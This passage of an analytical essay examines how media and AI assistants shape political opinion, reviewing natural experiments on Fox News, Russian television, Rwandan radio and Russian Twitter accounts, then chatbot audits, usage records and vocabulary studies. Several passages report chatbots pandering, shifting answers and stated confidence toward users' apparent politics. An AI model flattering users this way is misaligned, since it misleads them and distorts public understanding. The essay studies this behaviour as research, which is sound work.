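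*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2014) relied on a different accident, Fox's channel number in the cable line-up, rather than on which towns got Fox first. The number affects how many people watch, but it doesn't correlate with the demographics that predict viewing and voting, or with how much local satellite customers watch Fox. If cable companies had given Fox a good number wherever people already liked it, satellite customers in those places would watch it more too.

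Fox News may also have changed votes without changing beliefs. It seems to have raised turnout, particularly in Democratic districts, and a conservative who starts voting has not necessarily changed any opinion. But the Republican vote share in Senate races rose by about 0.7 points where Fox was available, even though the channel barely covered most of those races. DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as a sign that viewers moved to the right in general and were not just impressed by Bush.

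### Russian television in Ukraine and radio in Rwanda

Russian analogue television signals used to cross the border into Ukraine, where the terrain gave some settlements a clear picture and their neighbours none. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared how these places voted in the two national elections of 2014, held shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. They estimate that Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. They also surveyed individuals and found that it had changed attitudes, so it did more than get existing supporters to vote.

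The broadcasts persuaded people with a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates, while people hostile to Russia either did not respond or moved further away from it. The overall effect favoured Russia because the border region had long leaned pro-Russian.

This is the study's main limit, because the same broadcasts could have had a different average effect elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they raise pro-Russian voting by 6 points among sympathisers and lower it by 3 points among opponents. The average effect would be +3.3 points in a region with 70% sympathisers and −1.2 points in a region with 20%, and both regions would become more polarised. In a region with one sympathiser for every two opponents, the average would not change.

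A source's influence may also depend on what else its audience can watch. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when only one national television channel was independent of the government. They estimate that the channel cut the governing party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, many times the effect of Fox. In the Fox study, every ten additional cable channels in a town reduced the effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points. Both results fit the idea that a source has more influence when people have little else to watch, though Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2000 differed in many other ways.

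*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) applied the same method to the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott used the positions of the station's two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain to work out which parts of each village could receive it. He then compared villages within the same commune, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills that happened to block the signal. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

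He attributes about 51,000 of roughly half a million prosecutions, or 10%, to the broadcasts. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. RTLM's broadcasts drew an estimated 6,000 people into militia violence in villages with reception, and 16,000 more through their effect on neighbouring villages. A simple comparison of villages with and without a signal would have missed most of this, because it would have counted people affected indirectly as unaffected.

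Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened, and only about a third of households owned a radio. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning introduces his own critique, which questions whether the station contributed meaningfully to the violence at all. He argues that signal coverage is a poor measure of who listened. FIRE is an American free-speech organisation, so it has an interest in the answer. Poor information about listening would normally make an effect look smaller than it was. The objection is serious only if hardly anyone in the covered villages listened to the broadcasts or heard about them from others, because something else must then explain the extra violence there.

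Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence*, interviewed perpetrators and concluded that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide, although it had effects under some conditions. An estimate of 10% is compatible with that conclusion. But the figure measures participation, and RTLM also told listeners that the government would not punish killers and would treat those who refused as accomplices of the enemy, so a man could have joined in out of fear or greed without changing what he thought of his neighbours.

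### Russian accounts and 1,496 Twitter users

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured individual users' exposure to the agency's 2016 campaign. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers listed the accounts each respondent followed and retrieved everything those accounts had posted over eight months, some 1.2 billion posts. They then picked out the tweets from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. With this method, they could determine which of these tweets might have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read.

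One per cent of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Most respondents got the tweets through retweets by people they followed, rather than by following the accounts themselves. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

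The agency's tweets were also a small part of the political content people saw. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 of them a day, along with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. A few heavily exposed users pulled up the average of 4, and the median was zero.

Comparing the opinions of exposed and unexposed people would have shown little except that Republicans and Democrats disagree. Eady and colleagues instead looked at how each person changed:

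ΔY = α + βX + error

ΔY is the change in a person's answer between the first and last waves, and α is the average change among people with no exposure. X is exposure, and β is the relationship between exposure and change. X is measured either as whether any Russian tweet appeared in the person's feed or as the logarithm of one plus the number of those tweets, so going from 0 tweets to 9 counts the same as going from 9 to 99. Anything constant about a person, such as upbringing or a settled loyalty to a party, affects both answers equally and drops out of ΔY.

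Comparing each person's answers over time does not remove influences that change during the campaign. Someone who was warming to Trump over the summer might have followed more pro-Trump accounts and so received more Russian tweets, which would make the tweets look persuasive when they weren't. The estimate could also be too low. A strong Republican who already gave the most pro-Trump answer in April could not move further up the scale, so the tweets could have hardened that view without changing ΔY. The comparison also misses any effect the agency had before April, because that effect is already part of the starting point. Eady and colleagues say that their estimates cannot confidently be called causal.

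The survey asked people for their positions on eight issues, including a border wall and a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States, and for their ideology. Respondents also placed Trump and Clinton on the same nine scales, which showed how polarised they thought the candidates were and brought the number of outcomes to 18. The estimated relationships with exposure averaged about 0.05 SD for people's own positions and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation. Only two coefficients were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that exposure made the candidates seem further apart.

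Exposure to the tweets changed voting for Trump by an estimated −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only 0.23, and each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. However, the interval describes only Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the true effect were at the top of the interval and the same in every state, about 0.16% of all voters would have switched, changing the margin by a third of a point. That would have been enough to decide Michigan but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three. The data therefore make it unlikely that these tweets directly decided the election, though less clearly than the central estimate alone suggests.

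### How to show that an effect is small

When a study finds no significant effect, the effect may be negligible or the study may have been too small to find it. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The researcher chooses a limit, for example 0.2 SD, below which an effect would count as small, then tests whether the data are compatible with an effect above +0.2 SD and whether they are compatible with one below −0.2 SD. If the data are compatible with neither, the true effect probably lies between the limits. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between them.

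Suppose two studies both estimate an effect of 0.05 SD, the first with a standard error of 0.06 and the second with a standard error of 0.12. Neither result is significant. The first study's 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so it excludes effects larger than 0.2 SD. The second study's interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so its author can't exclude such effects and should say only that the question is open.

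Eady and colleagues could exclude relationships larger than 0.2 SD for all but one of their 18 outcomes. This is a much better result than "no significant effect", but 0.2 SD is a generous limit, equal to 5 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. A campaign that moved opinion on immigration by 3 points would have been a great success for the agency, and its effect could still have fallen below that limit.

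The study also covers only one route of influence, leaving out Facebook and Instagram, images and videos, and the hacking that accompanied the social media campaign. And because the estimates rest mainly on a small number of heavily exposed people, most of them already committed Republicans, they provide little evidence of how the same tweets would have affected undecided voters.

An earlier study by Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no effect of the agency's accounts on the beliefs of American Twitter users. Although the Carnegie review describes it as a study of the 2016 election, its data come from late 2017, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. Bail and colleagues followed people for only a month, but they looked at users who had interacted with the accounts, which is better evidence of attention than having a tweet in their feed. Neither study had a source of exposure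 unrelated to people's politics, so their agreement is weaker support for the finding of no effect than it would otherwise be.

Stronger support comes from ordinary election campaigns, where researchers can randomly assign who gets a leaflet or a visit. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect on candidate choice close to zero. In a later experiment, they found that targeted television advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ policy changed opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. It would be surprising if a few retweets from St Petersburg had done much more than professional campaigns with open budgets.

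These experiments and the Fox study measure different things, so their results need not conflict. A leaflet experiment estimates the effect of one more message on voters who have already heard from both sides for months. The Fox study estimates the effect of up to four years of access to a new channel, which people could watch every day and which most of them did not think of as a campaign. Part of the Fox effect probably also came from turnout, and campaigns are better at getting people to vote than at changing whom they vote for. In the experiments that DellaVigna and Kaplan reviewed, visits and phone calls got between 4 and 26% of the non-voters they reached to vote. Daily use makes an AI assistant more like the channel than a leaflet, although most of its users are not asking about politics.

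### Influence through alarm

Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Many Americans came to doubt whether the 2016 result was legitimate, partly because they believed that Russia had swung it. That doubt may have made people readier to accept claims of fraud in 2020. On this argument, the campaign could have worked even if the agency's tweets persuaded hardly anyone, because journalists and politicians described it as powerful once it was discovered.

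The argument is plausible but easy to abuse. Someone who counts both persuasion and public alarm about failed persuasion as success can never find an operation that failed. There are also obvious rival explanations. Supporters of a losing candidate often trust an election less than the winner's supporters do, and in 2020 Trump was telling his supporters directly that the vote was fraudulent.

An experiment could test the claim that alarm about foreign propaganda lowers trust in elections. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three news reports. The first would describe a foreign operation and how many people it reached, the second would add experts' fears that it had changed the result, and the third would add the evidence that it had changed few minds. A control group would read about something else. If the claim is right, trust in elections should fall most among readers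 of the second report and should still be lower some weeks later. Comparing readers of the third report with the control group would show whether people can learn about an operation without losing trust.

That would show what a single article does. Estimating the effect of years of coverage would require something closer to a natural experiment. Sometimes a polling company is in the middle of a survey when news of an operation breaks. If nothing else important happens that week, researchers can fairly compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. This comparison could detect an immediate loss of trust but not a slow one. The same two methods would work for AI assistants, since reports that chatbots are manipulating voters could damage confidence in an election even if the chatbots had persuaded nobody.

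### Exposure by accident

The clearest positive findings about propaganda come from places where exposure varied for reasons unrelated to people's existing beliefs. Such variation makes a finding trustworthy whether or not it shows an effect. The leaflet experiments had the cleanest comparison, because a lottery determined exposure, and they found almost no effect. Eady and colleagues had far more detailed information about individuals than Yanagizawa-Drott, who did not know whether any villager had turned on a radio. He could still make a stronger causal claim because hills affected which villages could receive the broadcasts, regardless of what the villagers believed.

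Nothing like those hills determines who is exposed to an unintended slant in an AI assistant. A company can usually offer the same model to a whole country on the same day, and people then decide for themselves how much to use it and what to ask.

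## Indirect measures of AI influence

With no accident of geography to help them, most researchers who study AI assistants measure something near belief rather than belief itself. They test what the models say, count what users ask about, or look for the models' favourite words in other people's speech and writing. These proxies cover different parts of the chain from a model's answer to a public belief:

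| Proxy | What researchers observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Output slant | A model's answers to test questions | That users ask similar questions, accept the answers and retain them |
| Usage records | The subjects users raise and the help they want | That the answers leaned one way and that users accepted them |
| Vocabulary | The words people use afterwards | That the words came from a model and that beliefs came with them |

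### What the models say

In July 2024, a team at MIT began asking a dozen leading models 12,000 questions about the US presidential election almost every day. By the vote in November, it had collected more than 16 million answers, as Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They linked Harris more strongly with some of the adjectives Biden lost, such as "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". An audit from June would therefore have been a poor guide to the same models' answers in October. The team doesn't claim that the change of candidate caused these shifts, since other things were happening at the same time.

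The answers also changed, to varying degrees, when a question included a remark such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". An audit without such remarks measures the answers a model gives without information about the user. Many users have told their assistant a good deal about themselves, so they may get different answers.

A Danish audit from February and March 2026 found that AI models favoured different parties depending on the type of question. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on the questionnaires that Danish media use to match voters with candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all the models' answers placed them at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. The team then created fictional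 voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. This time the models favoured the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some never gave Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

A simple lean to the left would not produce that list, because it includes both the Red–Green Alliance, which is on the far left, and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Asking for a single recommendation can also make a tiny preference look large. If a model rates Liberal Alliance at 81 out of 100 for a certain kind of voter and the Conservatives at 80, it will recommend Liberal Alliance to every such voter. Yet a user who asked it to describe both parties might notice no lean.

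The University of Copenhagen team gave the models no background material, so their answers relied on what they had learned in training. This allows a clean comparison between models, but the public uses finished products, which often search the web and always follow the company's standing instructions. Grok's remarks about South Africa came from such an instruction, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. A company can test the exact product its users get. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its own checks for political bias in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), but it has an obvious interest in the results.

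### The Financial Times analysis

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to work out how chatbots' answers would affect public opinion. He concluded that social media polarises people and that AI may do the opposite. He estimated that Grok nudges people towards the centre-right and that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the centre-left, so that all four move people away from the extremes.

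James Rosen-Birch sets out the method in a hostile article in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, which were themselves language models, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's new view with a fixed weight:

new view = 0.8 × old view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

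Much of the conclusion follows from this formula. The invented figures below show the new views that the formula gives for three kinds of chatbot, on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

| User's old view | Chatbot tells everyone −1 | Chatbot repeats the user's view | Chatbot goes a quarter further than the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −6.6 | −8 | −8.4 |
| −2 | −1.8 | −2 | −2.1 |
| +8 | +6.2 | +8 | +8.4 |

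If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the gaps between users shrink by exactly 20%, whatever the answer is. Even a chatbot that always gave the most extreme answer on the scale would bring people closer together, although it would bring them together nearer that extreme. The data contribute only where the chatbots' answers fell and how far they changed with the user. To get from there to a claim about public opinion, Burn-Murdoch needs several premises:

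1. The survey data describe what people believed beforehand.
2. Simulated users get the answers that real people would get.
3. Real people move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's answer.
4. People of all views move by that same fraction.
5. Enough people have such conversations, and keep their new views, for public opinion to change.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, criticizes the survey data. After arguing with Burn-Murdoch online, the blogger came to think that the data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that its "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the people whom the chatbots supposedly moved away from extremism were ordinary Democrats. That is a good reason to drop the word "extreme", but the chatbots' answers could still have been closer to the middle of the scale than the users' answers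 were.

The same post suggests that the chatbots' tendency to please users may explain why opinion in the charts still looks polarised after the chatbots have influenced it. The formula offers a simpler explanation. Moving everyone a fifth of the way towards one point narrows the distribution without changing its shape, so a distribution with two peaks still has two peaks afterwards.

Rosen-Birch doubts that one language model persuading another can stand in for a model persuading a person. But Burn-Murdoch says he used a formula to calculate changes in the simulated users' views instead of measuring whether they changed their minds. The simulated users only had to draw realistic answers out of the chatbots. The stronger objection in UnHerd is that chatbots tend to side with whoever they are talking to. *AI Pandering*, another study with simulated users, supports this objection. Its users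 hinted at their politics without stating them, in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and did so most with users whose views were most extreme.

These results conflict less than they appear to. In Burn-Murdoch's formula, a chatbot that moves halfway from a fixed answer to the user's own view still shrinks the gaps between users, by 10% instead of 20%. The gaps stop shrinking only if the chatbot fully matches the user's view, and they grow only if it moves past that view. Researchers could therefore find pandering in most conversations without disproving convergence. To settle the question, they would have to measure how far chatbots shift their answers toward users' views, as well as how often.

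The weight of 20% is the weakest part of the analysis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a *Science* study of how well AI can persuade people, but Rosen-Birch points out that the models in that study were instructed to persuade. According to LSE, one of the universities involved, models trained in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training, and certain prompts made models up to 27% more convincing. An assistant that is only explaining a policy probably has less influence.

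In Burn-Murdoch's defence, the weight affects only the size of the result, not its direction. At 2%, the gaps between users would shrink by 2%. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also provides some evidence from real people. In its two randomised trials with representative American samples, AI significantly reduced polarisation. The trials show that chatbots can bring people closer together, but not that they do so when nobody intends them to.

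This defence works only if people of different views move by similar fractions. It would fail if moderates moved but committed partisans didn't. If opponents of the chatbot's view moved further from it, as some Ukrainians did in response to Russian television, the gaps in opinion could grow.

The case for convergence is stronger on questions of fact. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that language models bring people's views of reality closer together, whereas social media drove them further apart. The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, builds on this argument and expects chatbots to spread expert knowledge. He thinks people may accept it more readily from a machine that doesn't condescend to them. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are over-represented among people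 who post on social media. A user who already believes such a theory is therefore likely to meet disagreement. However, *AI Pandering* found that chatbots' stated confidence in the same facts varied with the user's apparent politics.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis is reasonable evidence about what chatbots tell people with different views, but it contains no evidence about how much those people change their minds or how many people have such conversations.

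### What people ask

For the number of political conversations, researchers can turn to records of use. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Anthropic's counts for Claude run from about 0.01% to about 10%, depending on what the company was counting and when:

| What counts | Whose conversations | Share |
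|---|---|---|
| Any user message about public power or government | Three public collections, 2023–2025 | 3.9% |
| Politics or public record as the main topic | US Claude users, April–May 2026 | about 0.5% |
| Anything touching on politics, policy or social issues | US Claude.ai users, one week in early autumn 2026 | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | The same | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | The same | about 0.01% |
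| Politics, broadly defined | US Claude.ai users, Election Day 2026 | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | The same | over 5% |

The second row comes from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released. The next three come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which is based on 250,000 conversations. The last two come from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

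Two estimates of the share of Claude conversations about politics, about 0.5% in spring and 5.75% in autumn, differ by a factor of more than ten. The approaching midterms probably explain a little of the gap, since Claude users in states with May primaries talked about politics about 20% more that month than they otherwise would have. Most of it must come from different definitions. The spring figure covers only conversations that were mainly about politics, while the autumn figure covers any conversation that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services.

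Zu's definition is also broad, covering complaints to public agencies and questions about benefits as well as parties and elections. A conversation counts as political if it contains even one such message, so longer ones have more chances to qualify. In WildChat, the largest collection, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Elections and voting were the main subject of only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations.

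The measured share of political conversations depends as much on the sample as on the definition of "political." WildChat holds conversations from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to let researchers keep the text, and 3.3% of them were political. The share was 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes mostly from a site where people compare models. It was 18.7% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users chose to publish through share links, presumably because people share what they think others will find interesting. ShareChat supplies only 3% of Zu's conversations but about 14% of the political ones. Without it, the overall share would be about 3.4%.

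Zu used a language model to label the messages and compared its labels with human coders' labels for 3,000 of them. The model caught 92% of the messages that the humans considered political, but 23% of those it labelled political were not. If it made errors at the same rates throughout the data, the true share of political messages would be a little over 3%. But Zu deliberately included different kinds of message in the check, so the error rates may differ in the rest of the data.

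Most political use of AI assistants is practical. In Zu's data, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% offered an opinion or an argument. Requests for voting advice are rarer still, making up about one in fifty of the conversations about elections in Anthropic's autumn sample. Auditors who ask a chatbot whom to vote for, or whether it agrees with a list of statements, are therefore testing answers that few users request. Any slant that most users encounter is in explanations and summaries, where it is harder to measure.

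All these figures are counts of conversations, but they are easily misread as counts of people. Suppose that every user has 20 conversations a week for ten weeks before an election, and that 0.51% of them concern the election. If all users are equally likely to raise the subject, about 64% of them will do so at least once. If a small group of enthusiasts has all the election conversations, that share will be much lower. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 adults, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research political issues around the 2024 general election. That was 13% of all eligible voters, a large share for a use that accounts for so few conversations. Rare uses can also matter a great deal to the people who have them, as Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue about emotional attachment to chatbots in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*.

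The share of Claude conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in the autumn sample, so an average week understates how much people rely on an assistant just before they vote. The Election Day share was also about five times the peak of just over 1% that Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported, but the difference does not measure growth in such use since 2024. The earlier figure covered several weeks and all the company's products, including the service that lets other companies' software use Claude.

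In the midterms, users were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote if the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. Voters in these contests often have little other information, and Fox News had more influence in towns where viewers had fewer other channels. So voters may be most open to an assistant's influence in contests that pollsters rarely cover.

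### Election night

Usage records also contain people's opinions, which makes them tempting as a cheap substitute for a poll. Zu's analysis of the 2024 US presidential election gives a reason to be careful. The Associated Press called the race for Trump on 6 November, and Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the call:

Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + error

Here Y is a feature of a conversation, such as whether the user took a political stance. The time since the call is r, which is negative beforehand, and D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The equation fits one straight line to the earlier conversations and another to the later ones, giving more weight to those closest to the call. The gap between the lines at the moment of the call is τ, which is the effect of the result if nothing else changed suddenly at that moment.

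The share of American conversations that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point elsewhere. Among political conversations in the United States, the share in which users took a stance rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither share changed detectably outside the country. Stance-taking rose just as much in American conversations about political subjects other than the election, so the increase isn't explained by people talking more about the election.

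The method cannot time the effect to the minute. The jump remained when Zu moved the cut-off six hours earlier, probably because viewers could see where the count was heading, but most of it disappeared when Zu moved the cut-off six hours later. That pattern fits a reaction to the news of the result.

Zu's results show that opinions in chat records can change sharply within hours because of the news alone. A researcher who tracked those opinions across the release of a new model would have to rule out such events before attributing a change to the model. The results don't measure the assistant's influence, because Zu looked only at what users wrote and left out the replies. They also don't show that individual users became more partisan. Conversation length, language and type of model did not jump at the time of the call, but Zu had no record of users' politics, and angrier people may have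 been more likely to open a chatbot that night.

### Borrowed words

Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and researchers have looked for those words in human language. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They compared how often each word appeared in 2024 with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. From the excess, they concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

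This is a kind of counterfactual, and it is fairly convincing because probably nothing else would have made thousands of biologists start using the word "delve" at the same time. But it mostly measures how much text models wrote or edited. An author who pastes in a polished paragraph has not necessarily adopted a new word, let alone a new idea.

Speech is better evidence than writing of what people have absorbed. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied recordings of academic talks and, in a later version, podcasts. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours, including "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", rose abruptly after its release. Speakers can read from a script that a model wrote, so Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used unscripted conversation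 from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate rise in such words after 2022 but no consistent change in their ordinary synonyms, which a general turn towards formal speech should also have affected. People who make technology podcasts probably use chatbots more than most, so the rise may be smaller in the rest of the population.

Some of these speakers presumably learned the words from a model, directly or through other people, but it doesn't follow that they learned any opinions from it. The word "delve" expresses no opinion, so a socialist and a libertarian can both start using it without changing their politics. People can also take a belief from an assistant and express it entirely in their own words.

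Researchers could instead track words that carry a political view. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax", and someone who switches from one name to the other may well have changed their mind about the tax. If assistants consistently preferred one name, its spread would be more relevant to public belief than the spread of "delve". It would also be much harder to attribute to assistants, because politicians and newspapers deliberately promote such terms.

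### What each proxy can rule out

The dates in an archive of a model's answers can rule out some explanations for a change in belief. If a model didn't make a claim in repeated tests before May, it probably didn't cause a rise in belief in that claim in April. An audit showing that a model tells left-wing and right-wing users opposite things can also be evidence against the model having shifted the whole public in one direction. Finding no slant is weaker evidence because it applies only to the questions, dates and kind of user tested, and the MIT answers changed over time and with what users said about themselves.

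Usage records can set an upper limit on how many people change their votes after asking an AI assistant for voting advice. Suppose Claude's users average 20 conversations a week for ten weeks, and 0.01% of those conversations ask for voting advice. That is an average of 0.02 requests per user, so at most 2% of users asked. About 6% of American adults use Claude, so these requests could have changed the votes of at most 0.12% of adults, even if every user who asked followed the advice. This excludes anyone those users persuaded in turn. A researcher would have to raise the limit to allow for the surge in requests around Election Day, but it would probably still be low.

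The limit is too high to be useful for politics in the broad sense. At a rate of 5.75%, the average user would have between eleven and twelve conversations that touched on politics, policy or social issues.

Vocabulary rules out the least of these indirect measures, because a group of people could adopt the models' opinions without picking up the words that models use unusually often. Still, those words have become more common in unscripted speech, which makes it hard to argue that people use assistants without absorbing anything from them.

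## Attributing a change in opinion to AI assistants

Suppose a polling company interviews the same Americans in January and July. Support for rent control has risen by 5 points among heavy users of AI assistants and by 1 point among people who never use them. The assistants may have caused the extra 4 points, but the poll can't rule out several other explanations.

### Who uses assistants and what they ask

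Heavy users differ from other people before any assistant influences them. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats used AI frequently at work in early 2026, compared with 25% of Republicans. The gap was no longer statistically significant among workers with the same level of education, and it reversed among workers in the same occupations and industries. Education matters so much because 57% of the Democrats in the paper's 2024 and 2025 Gallup panel data had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans.

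A researcher who knows people's education and jobs can therefore correct for most of this partisan imbalance. The correction is harder if graduates' opinions are already changing at a different rate from everyone else's. If graduates were becoming more supportive of rent control regardless of AI, heavy AI users would seem to be moving towards it too, because so many of them are graduates.

Use at work is also a poor guide to who asks about politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% of whom said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among voters under 35, 8% among those over 65, and 9% among those undecided about the congressional elections. If undecided voters are the easiest to persuade, the people who ask chatbots about candidates could be harder to persuade than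 the electorate as a whole.

Existing beliefs also shape the questions people ask. A tenant might ask how rent control would protect her, while her landlord asks why rent control reduces the supply of housing. Both can get accurate answers, but each answer will favour the view its question assumed. A researcher with the transcripts would find that people who received favourable answers about rent control tend to support it, although they supported it before they asked. A sycophantic assistant would strengthen this pattern. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to change how people understand politics.

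### News and new models

News can affect everyone at once, as it did when the 2024 election result changed what Americans typed into chatbots within hours. If rents jumped and every group reacted equally, subtracting the non-users' change in opinion from the heavy users' change would remove the effect. But a jump in rents matters most to tenants. If tenants are younger than homeowners on average, and younger people use assistants more, then heavy users' opinions will change more than non-users' even if chatbots have no influence.

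Models also change without notice. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that model behaviour changes with each release, so its results may not hold in future. Someone who used ChatGPT from January to July may have talked to several models under one name. If its answers leaned towards rent control until April and against it afterwards, some users could have changed their minds twice and ended where they began, and the poll would show no effect. As with Grok, a researcher needs dated copies of the answers to know what users could have seen.

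### What people would have read instead

An assistant may also repeat what its user would have found elsewhere. If it summarises the same newspaper articles that a search engine would have listed, any resulting change in the user's opinion comes from the articles rather than the assistant.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility for the UK AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Participants first used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two randomly assigned topics from these four and rated all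 the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much people's answers change when they simply answer the same questions twice.

Participants also rated progressive and conservative opinions on the same topics. The table gives the main estimates in log-odds, where zero means no effect, with 95% intervals.

| What changed | Effect of researching a topic | Extra effect of using a chatbot instead of search |
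|---|---|---|
| Belief in true statements relative to false ones | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive opinions relative to conservative ones | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |

The second row shows that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Researching a topic with a chatbot moved people in a progressive direction compared with not researching it at all, but had no detectable effect on their opinions compared with using a search engine. A study without the search group could have reported that chatbots push the British public to the left.

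Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of a difference between the two methods, but they go a little too far in calling the methods equally effective, because their experiment can't exclude a moderate difference. They decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they point out that their interval for the difference contains this whole range. But to show equivalence, the range must contain the whole interval. Their interval runs up to 0.13, which is half the average effect of researching a topic.

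In separate trials with 1,711 people, the same team compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions it had instructed to flatter or persuade, and again found no detectable difference. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so opposite shifts in opinion could have cancelled out in the average.

Search is also only one of the things people might do without a chatbot. In the team's survey of UK adults after the 2024 general election, 54% had learned about politics from television in the previous four weeks, compared with 29% from internet search. Some people would not have looked anything up without a chatbot. Participants in the experiment finished their research in 17.9 minutes on average with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with search, and a quicker tool might lead people to look into questions they would otherwise have ignored. The experiment couldn't detect this because it required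 everyone to do research. Search engines now show AI summaries and chatbots now search the web, so repeating the experiment today would partly compare AI with AI.

Asking users whether an assistant influenced them does not solve the problem. In the survey, about half of the people who had used chatbots for political information said the chatbot had influenced their perspective, and 63% of those described the influence as liberal rather than conservative. Their views may have changed, but they could not know whether using a search engine would have changed their views in the same way, as it did for people in the experiment.

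*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI-written summaries of history shifted readers' political opinions even when the facts in them were correct.

### Repeated surveys of the same people

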